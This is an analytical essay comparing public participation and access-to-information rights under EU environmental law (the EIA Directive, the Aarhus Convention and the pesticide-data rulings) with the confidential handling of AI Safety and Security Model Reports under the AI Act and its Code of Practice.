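# Public participation, Aarhus Convention rights and the confidentiality of AI model reports

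## What is being compared

In the European Union, two kinds of developer write risk reports for public authorities, and both have an obvious interest in what their reports conclude. A company that wants to build a motorway, a power station or a chemical plant writes an environmental impact assessment report (EIA report), which describes the project's likely effects on its surroundings. A company that wants to release one of the most capable AI models writes a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), which describes the large-scale harm the model could cause, the safeguards against it and the reasons for releasing the model.

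After that, the two procedures differ. The EIA report becomes public, and residents and anyone else concerned can comment on it before an authority decides whether the project may go ahead. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, by the day the company launches the model, and no comment period follows. The confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the AI Act covers the report. The company does not have to publish the full report, only a shortened version under certain conditions.

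Defenders of this secrecy usually cite trade secrets and the danger of helping attackers. Environmental authorities have faced both objections for decades in files on refineries and nuclear plants, so environmental law is a natural comparison.

### The models and their supervisor

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, and another for the general-purpose AI models on which many such systems run. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Every provider of such a model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training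 content. The heavier duties, including risk assessment, apply only to models "with systemic risk".

*Article 3*, as the European Commission reproduces it online, defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold keeps changing because different models become the most advanced every few months. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

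Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetical steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

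National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but the AI Office alone enforces those on general-purpose models, as Marcelin explains. It has had the power to do so only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes a parliamentary answer in which the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, put the Office's staff at more than 140, with over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports them. So probably only a few dozen people have the job of reading a Model Report critically.

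The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, not a separate agency, and every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. A Model Report that reaches the Office is therefore held by an EU institution, and EU institutions have general duties to give the public access to the documents they hold.

### The Code of Practice, its signatories and the two AI documents

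The AI Act does not specify exactly how a company should assess systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, creates the Model Report.

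The Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign it. For companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that opts out of a chapter loses that advantage for the subjects the chapter covers.

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

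Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies on the day the European Commission first released the list, and an older copy of the Commission's page had 28. Eight names from that copy, most of them little known, are no longer listed, including Accexible and Lawise, and AI Studio Delta has been added. No leading AI developer has left. Meta never joined. Bertuzzi (2025) reported its refusal at the outset in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and it was still absent in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

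The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Model Reports exist. The Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and many signatories make models well below the frontier. Who has not signed matters more, because the duty to write a Model Report in this form comes from the Code. Meta, which has not signed, must still assess and limit the systemic risks of any model that qualifies, but it can choose another way to prove to the AI Office that it has done so.

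Companies that follow the chapter write two kinds of document. One is the Safety and Security Framework (Framework), a standing description of how the company handles systemic risk across all its models. It defines tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when the company will build a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must finish its Framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

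The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. Its main content is a detailed argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, along with the test results and safeguards that support it. The AI Office receives this report in full too, except where national security law requires redactions.

The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a company to create the report before it places the model on the EU market and to give the AI Office access to it by the time it does so. Some summaries put the deadline too early. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) has companies submitting the report "prior to release". If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the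 reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but not the full test results. A model can therefore be in use across Europe for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

The chapter does not forbid a company from publishing its Model Report. The company may even deliver the report to the AI Office through a publicly accessible link.

### Environmental impact assessment and the Aarhus Convention

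Environmental impact assessment (EIA) became a general requirement of European law in 1985, under a directive that still applies in amended form. Before an authority consents to a project likely to have significant effects on the environment, those effects must be assessed and the public must have a chance to respond. The developer supplies the EIA report, and the authority must take both the report and the public's comments into account when it decides.

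The Aarhus Convention of 1998 turned this kind of openness into a set of international rights. Governments negotiated it under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, and the EU and all 27 member states are parties. The European Commission's overview of the Convention describes three rights.

Access to information is the right to obtain environmental information that public authorities hold. This includes information about the state of the environment, policies and measures that affect it, and public health and safety where the state of the environment affects them.

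The right to public participation requires authorities to let the general public and environmental organisations contribute meaningfully to environmental decisions on projects and plans. Samwald and colleagues offer a weak counterpart, listing surveys, lay interviews and community consultations among the methods a developer might use to gather background information on a risk. The developer chooses the method and need not show participants a draft of the Model Report.

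Access to justice is the right to have a court or another independent body review whether authorities have respected the rights to information and participation, and environmental law more generally. The channels for AI models are narrower. A member of the public can use the AI Office's new complaint tool against the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. For complaints about the underlying models, the Office has a whistleblower tool for people who work with the providers and a separate channel for companies that build on the models. These channels let people and companies alert a regulator, but do not give them a right to have a court review what the regulator did.

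The Aarhus rights apply to national governments and, under a 2006 regulation, to EU institutions and bodies, including the Commission. Since 2021, environmental organisations have been able to request an internal review of a much wider range of EU decisions that they believe break environmental law, in any policy area. The Commission must therefore answer requests for environmental information, but the AI Act also requires it to keep Model Reports confidential.

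### Trade secrets and information hazards

A trade secret is information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Information does not meet that test just because its disclosure would embarrass a company, and a fact that competitors already know does not meet it either.

Suppose a company finds a new model architecture that halves the cost of training. Under the Code, it should summarise this advance in its Model Report, because a cheaper way to develop a dangerous capability changes the risk from everyone's models. A competitor who read the summary might be able to copy the idea. The commercially valuable fact is in the report because it bears on risk, so a reader could not dismiss it as irrelevant to safety.

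An information hazard is a risk that true information, once published, helps someone cause harm. For example, an outside tester might find a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the tester publishes the prompt before the company has fixed the fault, anyone can use it. Samwald and colleagues allow for this case by letting a company's disclosure procedure delay publication of outside evaluators' findings for no more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

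A leaked trade secret mainly harms the company that owned it, while leaked hazardous information may harm people with no connection to the company. The remedies also differ, because fixing a vulnerability can make a leaked attack method harmless, but a competitor that has learned a training method cannot be made to forget it. Some passages of a Model Report will contain both kinds of information. For example, a description of how a company protects its model against theft could interest a rival and a thief equally.

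### Two limits of the comparison

A public authority uses an EIA report to decide whether to grant consent. The AI Act requires no consent before the launch of a general-purpose model. Under the Code, the company itself defines what level of risk is acceptable, applies its own criteria and decides whether to proceed, then explains that decision to the AI Office in the Model Report. Marcelin describes how, under the Act, independent bodies assess high-risk AI systems before they enter the market, but general-purpose models have no such step.

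The AI Office still has substantial powers. *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Next Web, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now also demand to evaluate models before their release in Europe. Even if that is right, a power to inspect is not a permit system, because a company can launch a model without approval if the Commission has not chosen to examine it. The same article reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, when the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers.

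The lack of a consent decision weakens the comparison most for participation. An official has to take comments on an EIA report into account before deciding. Nobody would have to do that with comments on a Model Report unless the law assigned someone the task or the companies agreed to wait for comments. The right to information does not depend on a pending decision. It covers documents that an authority already holds, and the AI Office holds Model Reports.

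The other limit is that Aarhus rights cover only environmental matters. Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every company following the chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The environment appears elsewhere, between the protection of personal data and "non-human welfare" in a long list of examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks. A Model Report could therefore contain very little about the environment.

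Parts of a Model Report may well count as environmental information, since a radiological accident would contaminate land and water, and running large models takes a great deal of electricity. Whether they do depends on their content, not on which office holds them. But the Aarhus Convention does not apply to most of a Model Report and serves there only as a standard of comparison. A critic can ask why residents may read the risk assessment for a chemical plant while nobody outside the Commission may read the one for a model that could help someone attack the plant. The critic cannot, however, rely on the Convention to obtain the chapter on cyberattacks.

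## How environmental impact reports became public, 1985 to 2014

In 1985, people living near a planned chemical plant had a much weaker right to see its impact assessment than they have now. The first EIA Directive, which ministers adopted on 27 June that year, required authorities to make the developer's information available and to let the public concerned give an opinion "before the project is initiated". A government could read that as before construction started, even if the developer already had its permit. National law determined who counted as the public concerned, how long they had to respond and whether they could speak at a hearing. The authority had to announce its decision, but it had to give reasons only where national law required them. Governments had until July 1988 to put the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 1985/337*, 1985).

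The consolidated text of *Council Directive 85/337/EEC* (1985) lists amendments from 1997, 2003 and 2009. The 1997 amendment moved public comment ahead of the consent decision and required authorities to publish the main reasons for that decision. The 2003 amendment brought the Directive into line with the Aarhus Convention, and the 2009 amendment mostly concerned the underground storage of carbon dioxide. Directive 2011/92/EU then combined the original text and its amendments into a single law, which the EU revised in 2014.

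### Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention

Article 6 of the Convention covers decisions on whether to permit particular activities (FCDO, 2005). An annex lists the main ones, including refineries, nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Governments must also decide whether to apply the article to unlisted activities that may significantly affect the environment.

For these decisions, an authority must notify the public concerned early and give people enough time to prepare. It must let them examine the relevant information free of charge, except for material the Convention allows it to keep confidential. They may submit any comments they consider relevant, in writing or at a hearing. The authority must take "due account" of the outcome of the participation and publish its decision with the reasons.

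The article's most demanding requirements are on timing, including that participation take place "when all options are open". The Compliance Committee applied them strictly in its 2008 findings on a landfill in Lithuania. It considered ten working days too short for people to study the documents and prepare. It also held that consultation is no longer early once an authority has permitted an activity at a particular site without involving the public, even if a full impact assessment is still to come. Similar disputes have continued, and EEB (2026), a digest of the Committee's findings by a federation of environmental groups, has separate entries on how early and how effectively authorities notify people.

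### The procedure since 2014

The current rules are in *Directive 2011/92/EU* as amended in 2014 (EUR-Lex consolidated version). Some types of project always need an assessment. For others, the national authority decides whether the likely effects are significant enough to require one.

Article 5 makes the developer responsible for the EIA report, which must describe the project, its likely significant effects and the measures that would avoid or reduce them. The report must also describe the reasonable alternatives the developer studied and give the main reasons for the choice. It must include a non-technical summary of all this, so that a reader who cannot follow an air-dispersion model can still find out what the model predicts.

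The 2014 revision added some protection against a poor or slanted report. Competent experts must prepare the report, and the authority must have enough expertise, in-house or on call, to examine it. The authority can also demand any supplementary information from the developer that it needs to reach a conclusion.

**Article 6** requires the authority to inform the public electronically and by public notices or other suitable means. The notice covers the application, the authority in charge, the possible decisions, the timetable and where to find the documents. The public concerned then gets the developer's information and the main reports and advice the authority has received by then. This group includes anyone the decision is likely to affect or who has an interest in it, and environmental organisations that meet national requirements belong to it automatically. The public concerned has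 at least 30 days to comment on the EIA report and must be able to do so while all options are still open to the authority.

Article 8 requires the authority to take due account of the consultation results, but it does not give the public a veto. The Directive also allows an authority to approve a plant that it accepts will do some damage. Since 2014, a decision to grant consent must include the authority's reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects, any environmental conditions and, where appropriate, monitoring measures.

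Article 9 requires the authority to promptly publish its decision to grant or refuse consent. The authority must also publish the conditions, the main reasons, and a summary of the consultation results that explains how it incorporated or otherwise addressed them. A resident can therefore check whether the authority dealt with an objection and, if it didn't, use the published reasons in court.

Article 10 preserves the authority's duty to respect national rules on commercial and industrial confidentiality, including intellectual property. It does not define a trade secret or list the passages a developer may remove. Since 2014 it has applied "without prejudice" to the EU directive on access to environmental information, so a developer cannot use it to avoid that directive's limits on confidentiality when someone requests a document.

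### A new chemical plant

Suppose a company wants to build a plant on the edge of a town to manufacture a basic organic chemical on an industrial scale. The plant consists of several linked processing units, so it is on the list of projects that always need an assessment. The company's commercial advantage is a new catalyst that lets the reaction run at a lower temperature.

In the timeline below, the dates are invented and only the 30-day minimum comes from the Directive.

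| Stage | What a resident can read | What a resident can say | What the operator may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the company prepares its application | Whatever the company chooses to publish | No formal comment yet, though the Convention encourages companies to talk to neighbours at this point | Its unfiled plans and drafts |
| 1 April: the authority gives notice | The application, the timetable, the possible decisions and where to find the files | Questions to the authority | None of the particulars that the notice must contain |
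| 1 April to 1 May at the earliest: consultation | The EIA report, its non-technical summary and the main expert advice the authority already has | Any comment on the plant, its site, the alternatives or the report itself | The catalyst's recipe, exact operating conditions and customer contracts, where national law protects them |
| May to October: the authority examines the file | Relevant information that arrives after the notice | Further comments, if the authority reopens the consultation | The same protected details, and any in the new material |
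| November: decision | The consent or refusal, its conditions and reasons, and how the authority handled the comments | A legal challenge, if the resident meets the national conditions for bringing one | The protected details, but not the conditions of the consent |

Suppose the report predicts that the plant's fumes will stay below the legal limit at the nearest school. A resident notices that the company took its wind data from an airport 40 kilometres away, on the other side of a ridge. She can object to this without knowing anything about the catalyst. The authority can ask for new modelling, require a taller chimney or conclude that the airport data are good enough. Whichever it chooses, it must address the objections in its published reasons.

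The company can keep the recipe secret because the resident is asking about what leaves the plant. The report must still give the expected emissions by type and quantity, the plant's energy demand, and the nature and quantity of the materials it uses. This information can overlap with trade secrets, so under German permit law the operator marks the documents that contain them and files them separately. As far as it can without revealing the secrets, the operator must then describe those documents in the public file in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether and how far the plant could affect them.

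Deciding what to publish is harder if traces of a confidential catalyst end up in the wastewater, because part of the recipe is then also an emission. The law on requests for environmental information has had to deal with this conflict between confidentiality and disclosure. The environmental impact assessment (EIA) report must also cover the expected effects of major accidents where relevant, but separate rules on hazardous sites determine how much accident and security data the public can see.

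### Does participation change the decision?

The wind-data example shows how a comment could improve a decision. It is much harder to show that comments often do so, because nobody knows what the authority would have decided without them.

Jager, Newig and colleagues, a group based largely at Leuphana University in Germany, provide the broadest evidence in *Pathways to Implementation* (2020). They coded 305 published cases of public environmental decision-making on a common scheme so that they could compare the narrative accounts. They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once, to examine whether participation was associated with stronger environmental decisions and how it might have produced them.

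They found that participation generally improved the environmental standard of decisions. The effect was clearest where participants and organisers communicated intensively and where participants had some power over the decision. Part of the explanation was that participation brought the views of the various interests closer together and gave participants knowledge and skills.

The group returned to the question in *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?*, a 2023 article that also uses 305 cases. According to a conference abstract by Jager, Kochskämper and Newig, the cases come from 22 Western democracies, and the analysis compares more participatory processes with less participatory ones. Giving participants real decision-making power was again associated with stronger environmental provisions. Because the evidence is much the same, the article is better treated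 as a second analysis than as an independent replication.

The averages also hide failures. Jager, Challies and colleagues titled a conference paper *Participation improves environmental governance*, adding "but not always". Even a good plan may not be carried out. Challies, Newig and colleagues coded 307 cases, mostly from North America and Europe, to study whether participants' proposals inform policy and are carried out, a question they thought earlier research had neglected.

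*Can participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues, 2017) compared three participation exercises in water management. The process with two-way dialogue, good facilitation and voluntary commitments by participants produced the most effective plans and the best implementation. The comparison suggests why the form of participation matters. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but the result fits the larger data set.

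None of these studies assigned participation at random. Authorities may share power mainly where agreement is already likely, and scholars may prefer to write about unusually interesting cases. The cases also cover many kinds of environmental decision, so the results do not estimate what an EIA consultation achieves.

These studies offer limited support for the EIA Directive because their strongest results concern dialogue and shared decision-making, which the Directive allows but does not require. Its minimum is a notice, a set of documents and a month to send comments, and the evidence supports intensive participation better than it supports this minimum. The minimum may still be useful, because a single letter can expose a bad assumption, but the studies do not show how often that happens.

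### Delay, cost and capture

Critics of environmental assessment complain most often about delay. The European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)* cites the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness, which found that long and uncertain permit procedures hold up critical projects such as new power supply. These delays are awkward for environmentalists because some of the projects would cut emissions.

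The legal minimum for the comment period is 30 days, which is only a small part of a procedure that lasts years. Hearings, extra studies and lawsuits can add far more time. Ripa (2026), in *EU weicht Vogelschutz auf*, blames slow procedures on authorities' lack of staff and experts, and argues that shorter deadlines would make matters worse. She is a member of the European Parliament who opposes the current reform, and her press release gives no figures for how much time better staffing would save. Still, her explanation is compatible with the Draghi report's finding, because understaffing can make procedures too slow.

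The European Commission estimated that its December 2025 package of environmental reforms would save businesses around €1 billion a year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Latest EU ‘Omnibus’ covers environment* (2025). That figure is a poor measure of the cost of public participation, because the package also covers industrial emissions, the circular economy and geospatial data. The developer has to pay for the studies in an EIA report even if nobody outside the authority reads them. Publication adds the cost of a public version, and consultation adds the cost of answering comments.

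The objection about capture is that the people who comment are not a fair sample of the people a project affects. A well-funded association can hire lawyers and send a hundred pages, while a shift worker who would welcome a job at the plant may never see the notice. The Directive limits this problem but does not solve it. The authority must weigh the content of comments rather than count them as votes, and it must publish how it dealt with them. The developer is an organised interest too, and it has usually been talking to the authority for months before anyone else gets involved. Unequal participation is a good reason to take care over how much weight comments get and to seek out people who have not commented, but a poor reason to withhold the report from everyone.

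### The proposal to speed up assessments

On 10 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a regulation to address the complaint about delay, citing geopolitical and competitive pressure as well as the environmental crisis (*Speeding-up environmental assessments*, 2025). McCann FitzGerald's *The EU’s proposal on accelerating environmental assessments* describes a common set of faster procedures for all sectors, with further advantages for "strategic" ones.

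Those advantages have been contentious. At a committee debate in June 2026, the Parliament's lead negotiator, Emma Wiesner, wanted to delete the concept of a strategic project, but the Commission's representative objected (Agence Europe, *MEPS seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*).

The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) announced that national governments had agreed their position on 30 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reports that they kept the faster track but want a closed list of qualifying projects. They would also lengthen the Commission's proposed time limits so that authorities can complete every step the law requires.

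The governments also changed a clause on "substantial preclusion" to make it comply with the Aarhus Convention. Preclusion stops people from raising an argument in court if they did not raise it during the consultation. It would discourage objectors from saving their best points for a lawsuit, but it would also penalise a resident who discovered faulty wind data only after the consultation had closed. The EU Court of Justice ruled against a German rule of this kind in 2015.

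dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben* (2026) reports that the Parliament adopted its own position on 25 November 2026 by 367 votes to 268. Much of the criticism since then has concerned wildlife. Ripa objects that the text would in some circumstances let authorities treat the killing of protected animals as unintentional. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission must negotiate a final text, and the Irish government, which chairs the Council's meetings, wanted a deal by the end of the year. The three institutions had not announced one by early December, so the 2014 rules still apply, including the 30 days for comment.

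## The right to environmental information and the trade secret exception, 1998 to 2019

Someone who moves to a town a year after a chemical plant opens has missed the 30-day consultation on the plant. They can still ask a public authority for environmental information it holds, under Article 4 of the Aarhus Convention.

The right to environmental information conflicts with trade secret protection because authorities' files contain information that companies were required to submit. The most important court cases on this conflict concern pesticides. To sell a weedkiller in Europe, a company must give regulators its toxicity studies and details of the product's composition, and it usually wants to keep both from its competitors.

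### Who may ask, and for what

Under the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998), anyone may request environmental information without stating an interest, whatever their citizenship or place of residence. The authority must answer within a month, or within two if the information is voluminous and complex. It may charge a reasonable amount for supplying the information.

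Under the Convention, public authorities may charge no more than a reasonable amount for supplying environmental information. Moldova's state weather service charged an environmental group the equivalent of €35,700 for data on the flow and water quality of one river, according to Hafen (2025), a survey for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups. The Compliance Committee, which examines complaints that a party has breached the Convention, responded in 2021 that charges must relate to real costs such as copying and must not deter people from asking.

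Article 2(3) defines environmental information as information in any form about the state of air, water, soil, landscape and living things, including genetically modified organisms. The definition also covers anything that affects or is likely to affect them, from substances, noise and radiation to government policies, as well as the economic analysis used in environmental decisions. Information about human health and safety counts only where the state of the environment, or something acting through it, may affect people. A study of asthma beside a motorway would probably qualify, while a hospital's records of surgical errors would not.

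### The grounds for refusal

An authority may refuse a request that is manifestly unreasonable or too general. It may also withhold unfinished material or internal communications where national law or custom allows. Otherwise it must show that disclosure would adversely affect one of the eight interests listed in Article 4(4). These include public security, criminal inquiries, intellectual property, personal data and the environment, so an authority may withhold the location of a rare bird's nest.

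Article 4(4)(d) protects the confidentiality of commercial and industrial information, but only where the law protects that confidentiality for a legitimate economic interest. A company therefore cannot create the exception by marking a document "confidential", although the information does not have to meet the full definition of a trade secret. Under the same clause, authorities must still disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

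Article 4(4)(g) protects people who volunteer information. If a landowner showed the council a private survey of the wells on her farm and the council published it without her consent, other landowners might not share theirs. The exception does not apply if she had a legal duty to supply the survey, or if the authority could have imposed one. A company therefore cannot use the exception to protect data it could have been required to supply, even if it submits the data before being ordered to.

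That condition would matter if an AI company tried to rely on the exception for a Model Report. The company could argue that it volunteered the report by signing the Code of Practice, but it would have trouble arguing that it volunteered the report's risk information, because the AI Act requires the risk assessment anyway.

Authorities must interpret every ground for refusal in Article 4(4) narrowly, taking into account the public interest in disclosure and whether the information relates to emissions. If they can separate the confidential passages from the rest, they must release the rest. They must also give reasons for a refusal and explain how the applicant can challenge it.

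### One rule for governments, another for EU institutions

Two EU laws put these rights into effect. *Directive 2003/4/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) covers public authorities in the member states, which had until February 2005 to comply. It applies to information that an authority has "produced or received", including a company's own study once the regulator has a copy.

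The directive requires the authority to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the interest in refusal in every case. The authority cannot withhold information on emissions into the environment to protect commercial confidentiality, however valuable the secret. Nor can it withhold such information to protect someone who supplied it voluntarily, the privacy of personal data or the confidentiality of its own proceedings. It can still refuse on grounds of security, the course of justice or intellectual property if that interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

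*Regulation (EC) No 1367/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) applies to EU institutions and bodies. It adds environmental rules to the access-to-documents regulation, the general law on requests for EU documents. Where the requested information relates to emissions, the regulation deems an overriding public interest in disclosure to exist, so commercial interests cannot justify a refusal.

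The success of a copyright objection could depend on which of the two laws applies. For EU institutions, "commercial interests" include intellectual property, so the emissions rule also overrides a copyright objection, whereas a national authority must still weigh it. The EU regulation also has no separate exception for people who supply information voluntarily, so they have to rely on their commercial interests or another listed ground.

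These rules largely settle the case of the chemical plant whose confidential catalyst leaves traces in its wastewater. A resident can find out which substances are in the water and in what quantities, even if a rival could work out part of the catalyst's formula from the answer. The authority may still withhold the manufacturing steps and the customer contracts if the public-interest test favours secrecy.

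### Lettuce and the case-by-case rule

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Stichting Natuur en Milieu v College* (2010) that governments may not decide in advance that environmental information in certain kinds of business document is always confidential.

The case began in January 2005, when three Dutch campaign groups asked the national pesticide regulator for the information behind the residue limit for the fungicide propamocarb on lettuce, which was 15 milligrams per kilogram. The regulator consulted Bayer, which had taken over from the company that requested the limit. Bayer said the residue studies and field-trial reports contained commercial secrets, and in 2007 the regulator refused to release them.

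The Court of Justice held that the studies were environmental information, although they were about food, because they allowed people to verify the limit and because residues on lettuce could also spread into soil and groundwater. It also held that authorities must weigh secrecy against disclosure in each individual case. National legislation may give them criteria for doing so, but it may not excuse them from looking at the particular request.

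In case ACCC/C/2007/21, which concerned the European Community, the EU's forerunner, the Compliance Committee considered how much harm justifies a refusal to disclose. Hafen quotes its finding that the Convention requires disclosure where the public interest in it is significant and the harm relatively small. Some damage to a company is therefore not enough to justify a refusal. The Committee also rejected blanket secrecy in a Slovak case about nuclear information. *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a post by the English barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers, treats that case as in line with the Dutch ruling.

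### The two rulings of November 2016

A company has some chance of keeping information confidential under the public-interest test but almost none under the emissions rule, so companies and campaigners were bound to argue about what counts as information on emissions.

In 2010, according to Fieldfisher's *Access to official documents in pesticides*, Greenpeace's Dutch foundation and Pesticide Action Network Europe asked the Commission for documents on the first EU approval of glyphosate, a very widely used weedkiller. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 128/16* (2016) explains that the Commission released the documents except for part of a draft assessment report by Germany. The Commission said that this part would reveal the manufacturing process, the detailed chemical composition, the impurities and the make-up of the finished products.

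The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, ruled for the groups in October 2013. It found the information on impurities and product composition related to emissions in a "sufficiently direct manner". The Commission appealed in case C-673/13 P, and on 23 November 2016 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside. It held that a link to emissions, even a direct one, is not enough. Every ingredient of a weedkiller has some link to what lands on the field, so the lower court's test would have left very little of the commercial exception. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court to re-examine the pages.

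On the same day, the Court of Justice decided case C-442/14, *Bayer CropScience SA-NV, Stichting De Bijenstichting v College* (2016). Bijenstichting, a Dutch bee-protection association, had asked in 2011 for 84 documents about products containing the insecticide imidacloprid. The Dutch regulator at first refused to release any of them. After an appeal, it ordered the release of 35, including laboratory studies on bees and measurements of residues in soil, pollen and honey. It withheld the other 49 as commercially confidential. Both Bayer and the association challenged the decision, and the Dutch court asked the Court of Justice what the emissions rule covered.

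Bayer, the German government and the Commission wanted to limit the rule to releases from industrial installations. The Court refused, because a pesticide sprayed on a crop matters as much to the environment as smoke from a factory chimney. The Dutch government argued that the rule covered only facts about the release itself, such as its composition, quantity, date and place. The Court rejected that argument and included data on longer-term effects, because people need to understand what a release could do.

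In the glyphosate judgment, the Court held that information on emissions also includes information that lets the public check whether the authority assessed those emissions correctly. This gives outsiders a reason to see the evidence even when a competent regulator has already examined it, which is a stronger claim than a general right to be kept informed. That reasoning matters for risk assessment well beyond pesticides.

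Bayer had also invoked its property rights, its freedom to conduct a business, and an international agreement that protects unpublished test data. The Court of Justice answered that EU lawmakers had already balanced those interests when they wrote the emissions rule, and that the agreement allows disclosure where necessary to protect the public. If a document mixes emissions data with other secrets, the authority only has to release the emissions data, provided it can separate them from the rest.

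EU pesticide law lists information whose disclosure normally harms a company, such as the method of manufacture and a product's complete composition. The Court allowed authorities to treat this information as confidential until somebody requests it. The authority must then examine case by case whether the information concerns emissions and whether some other public interest justifies releasing it. The company may object at that point even if it never claimed confidentiality before.

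After the hearing, Bayer also asked whether letting people see the documents only in a reading room would be acceptable. The Court declined to reopen the argument, so the judgment does not settle whether supervised access could ever replace release.

### Foreseeable and hypothetical emissions

The Court limits the emissions rule mainly by requiring that the release be actual or foreseeable "under normal or realistic conditions of use". For a pesticide, those are the conditions under which the authority authorised it and which prevail where people will use it. Selling a product does not in general make its release foreseeable, but a pesticide's release is foreseeable because farmers release it whenever they use it as intended. The rule would presumably not cover the chemicals sealed inside a battery, because normal use does not release them.

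The Court of Justice gave enough guidance to sort the main kinds of pesticide data.

| Kind of information | Does the emissions rule apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residues in soil, pollen or honey after spraying | Yes | They result from a release |
| Measurements of how far spray drifts | Yes | Drift is also a result of the release |
| Toxicity under the worst conditions that could realistically occur | Yes | The study concerns effects of a foreseeable release |
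| A test meant to study a dose far above the authorised maximum | No | Nobody would release that dose in normal use |

Whether a study took place in a field or a laboratory does not decide the matter. Its purpose counts for more.

Information on a hypothetical release can still be environmental information, in which case the ordinary public-interest test applies and the company may be allowed to keep it secret. A study of what a pesticide warehouse would release if it exploded probably falls under this test, because an explosion is not normal use. A version of the emissions rule for AI would have the same limit, since a Model Report is largely about misuse and loss of control rather than normal use.

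The General Court applied this distinction to the German report on glyphosate in November 2018, when it dismissed the campaigners' action in case T-545/11 RENV. The report came from the EU's approval of the active substance, but the court reasoned that what reaches the environment depends on the finished products that national authorities authorise later and on the conditions they set. It concluded that the data on impurities and composition did not relate to emissions in the required sense, so the Commission could keep them confidential. The groups had won a ruling on the same pages in 2013, and the 2018 judgment came almost eight years after they had requested them.

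### The glyphosate studies

Meanwhile, a more consequential argument about glyphosate had started. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified the weedkiller as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. EFSA said the conclusions differed partly because it had looked at more studies. Some of the studies behind its conclusion belonged to the manufacturers and had never been published, so independent scientists could not check them.

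Anthony Tweedale had already asked EFSA for two toxicity studies, the "key studies" behind glyphosate's acceptable daily intake, which is the amount a person can consume every day without appreciable risk. According to the European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court in Cases T-716/14, T-329/17* (2019), which reproduces part of the court's press release, EFSA refused on the grounds that disclosure might seriously harm the companies' finances, that no overriding public interest justified it, that the studies did not relate to emissions, and that nobody needed them to verify the assessment.

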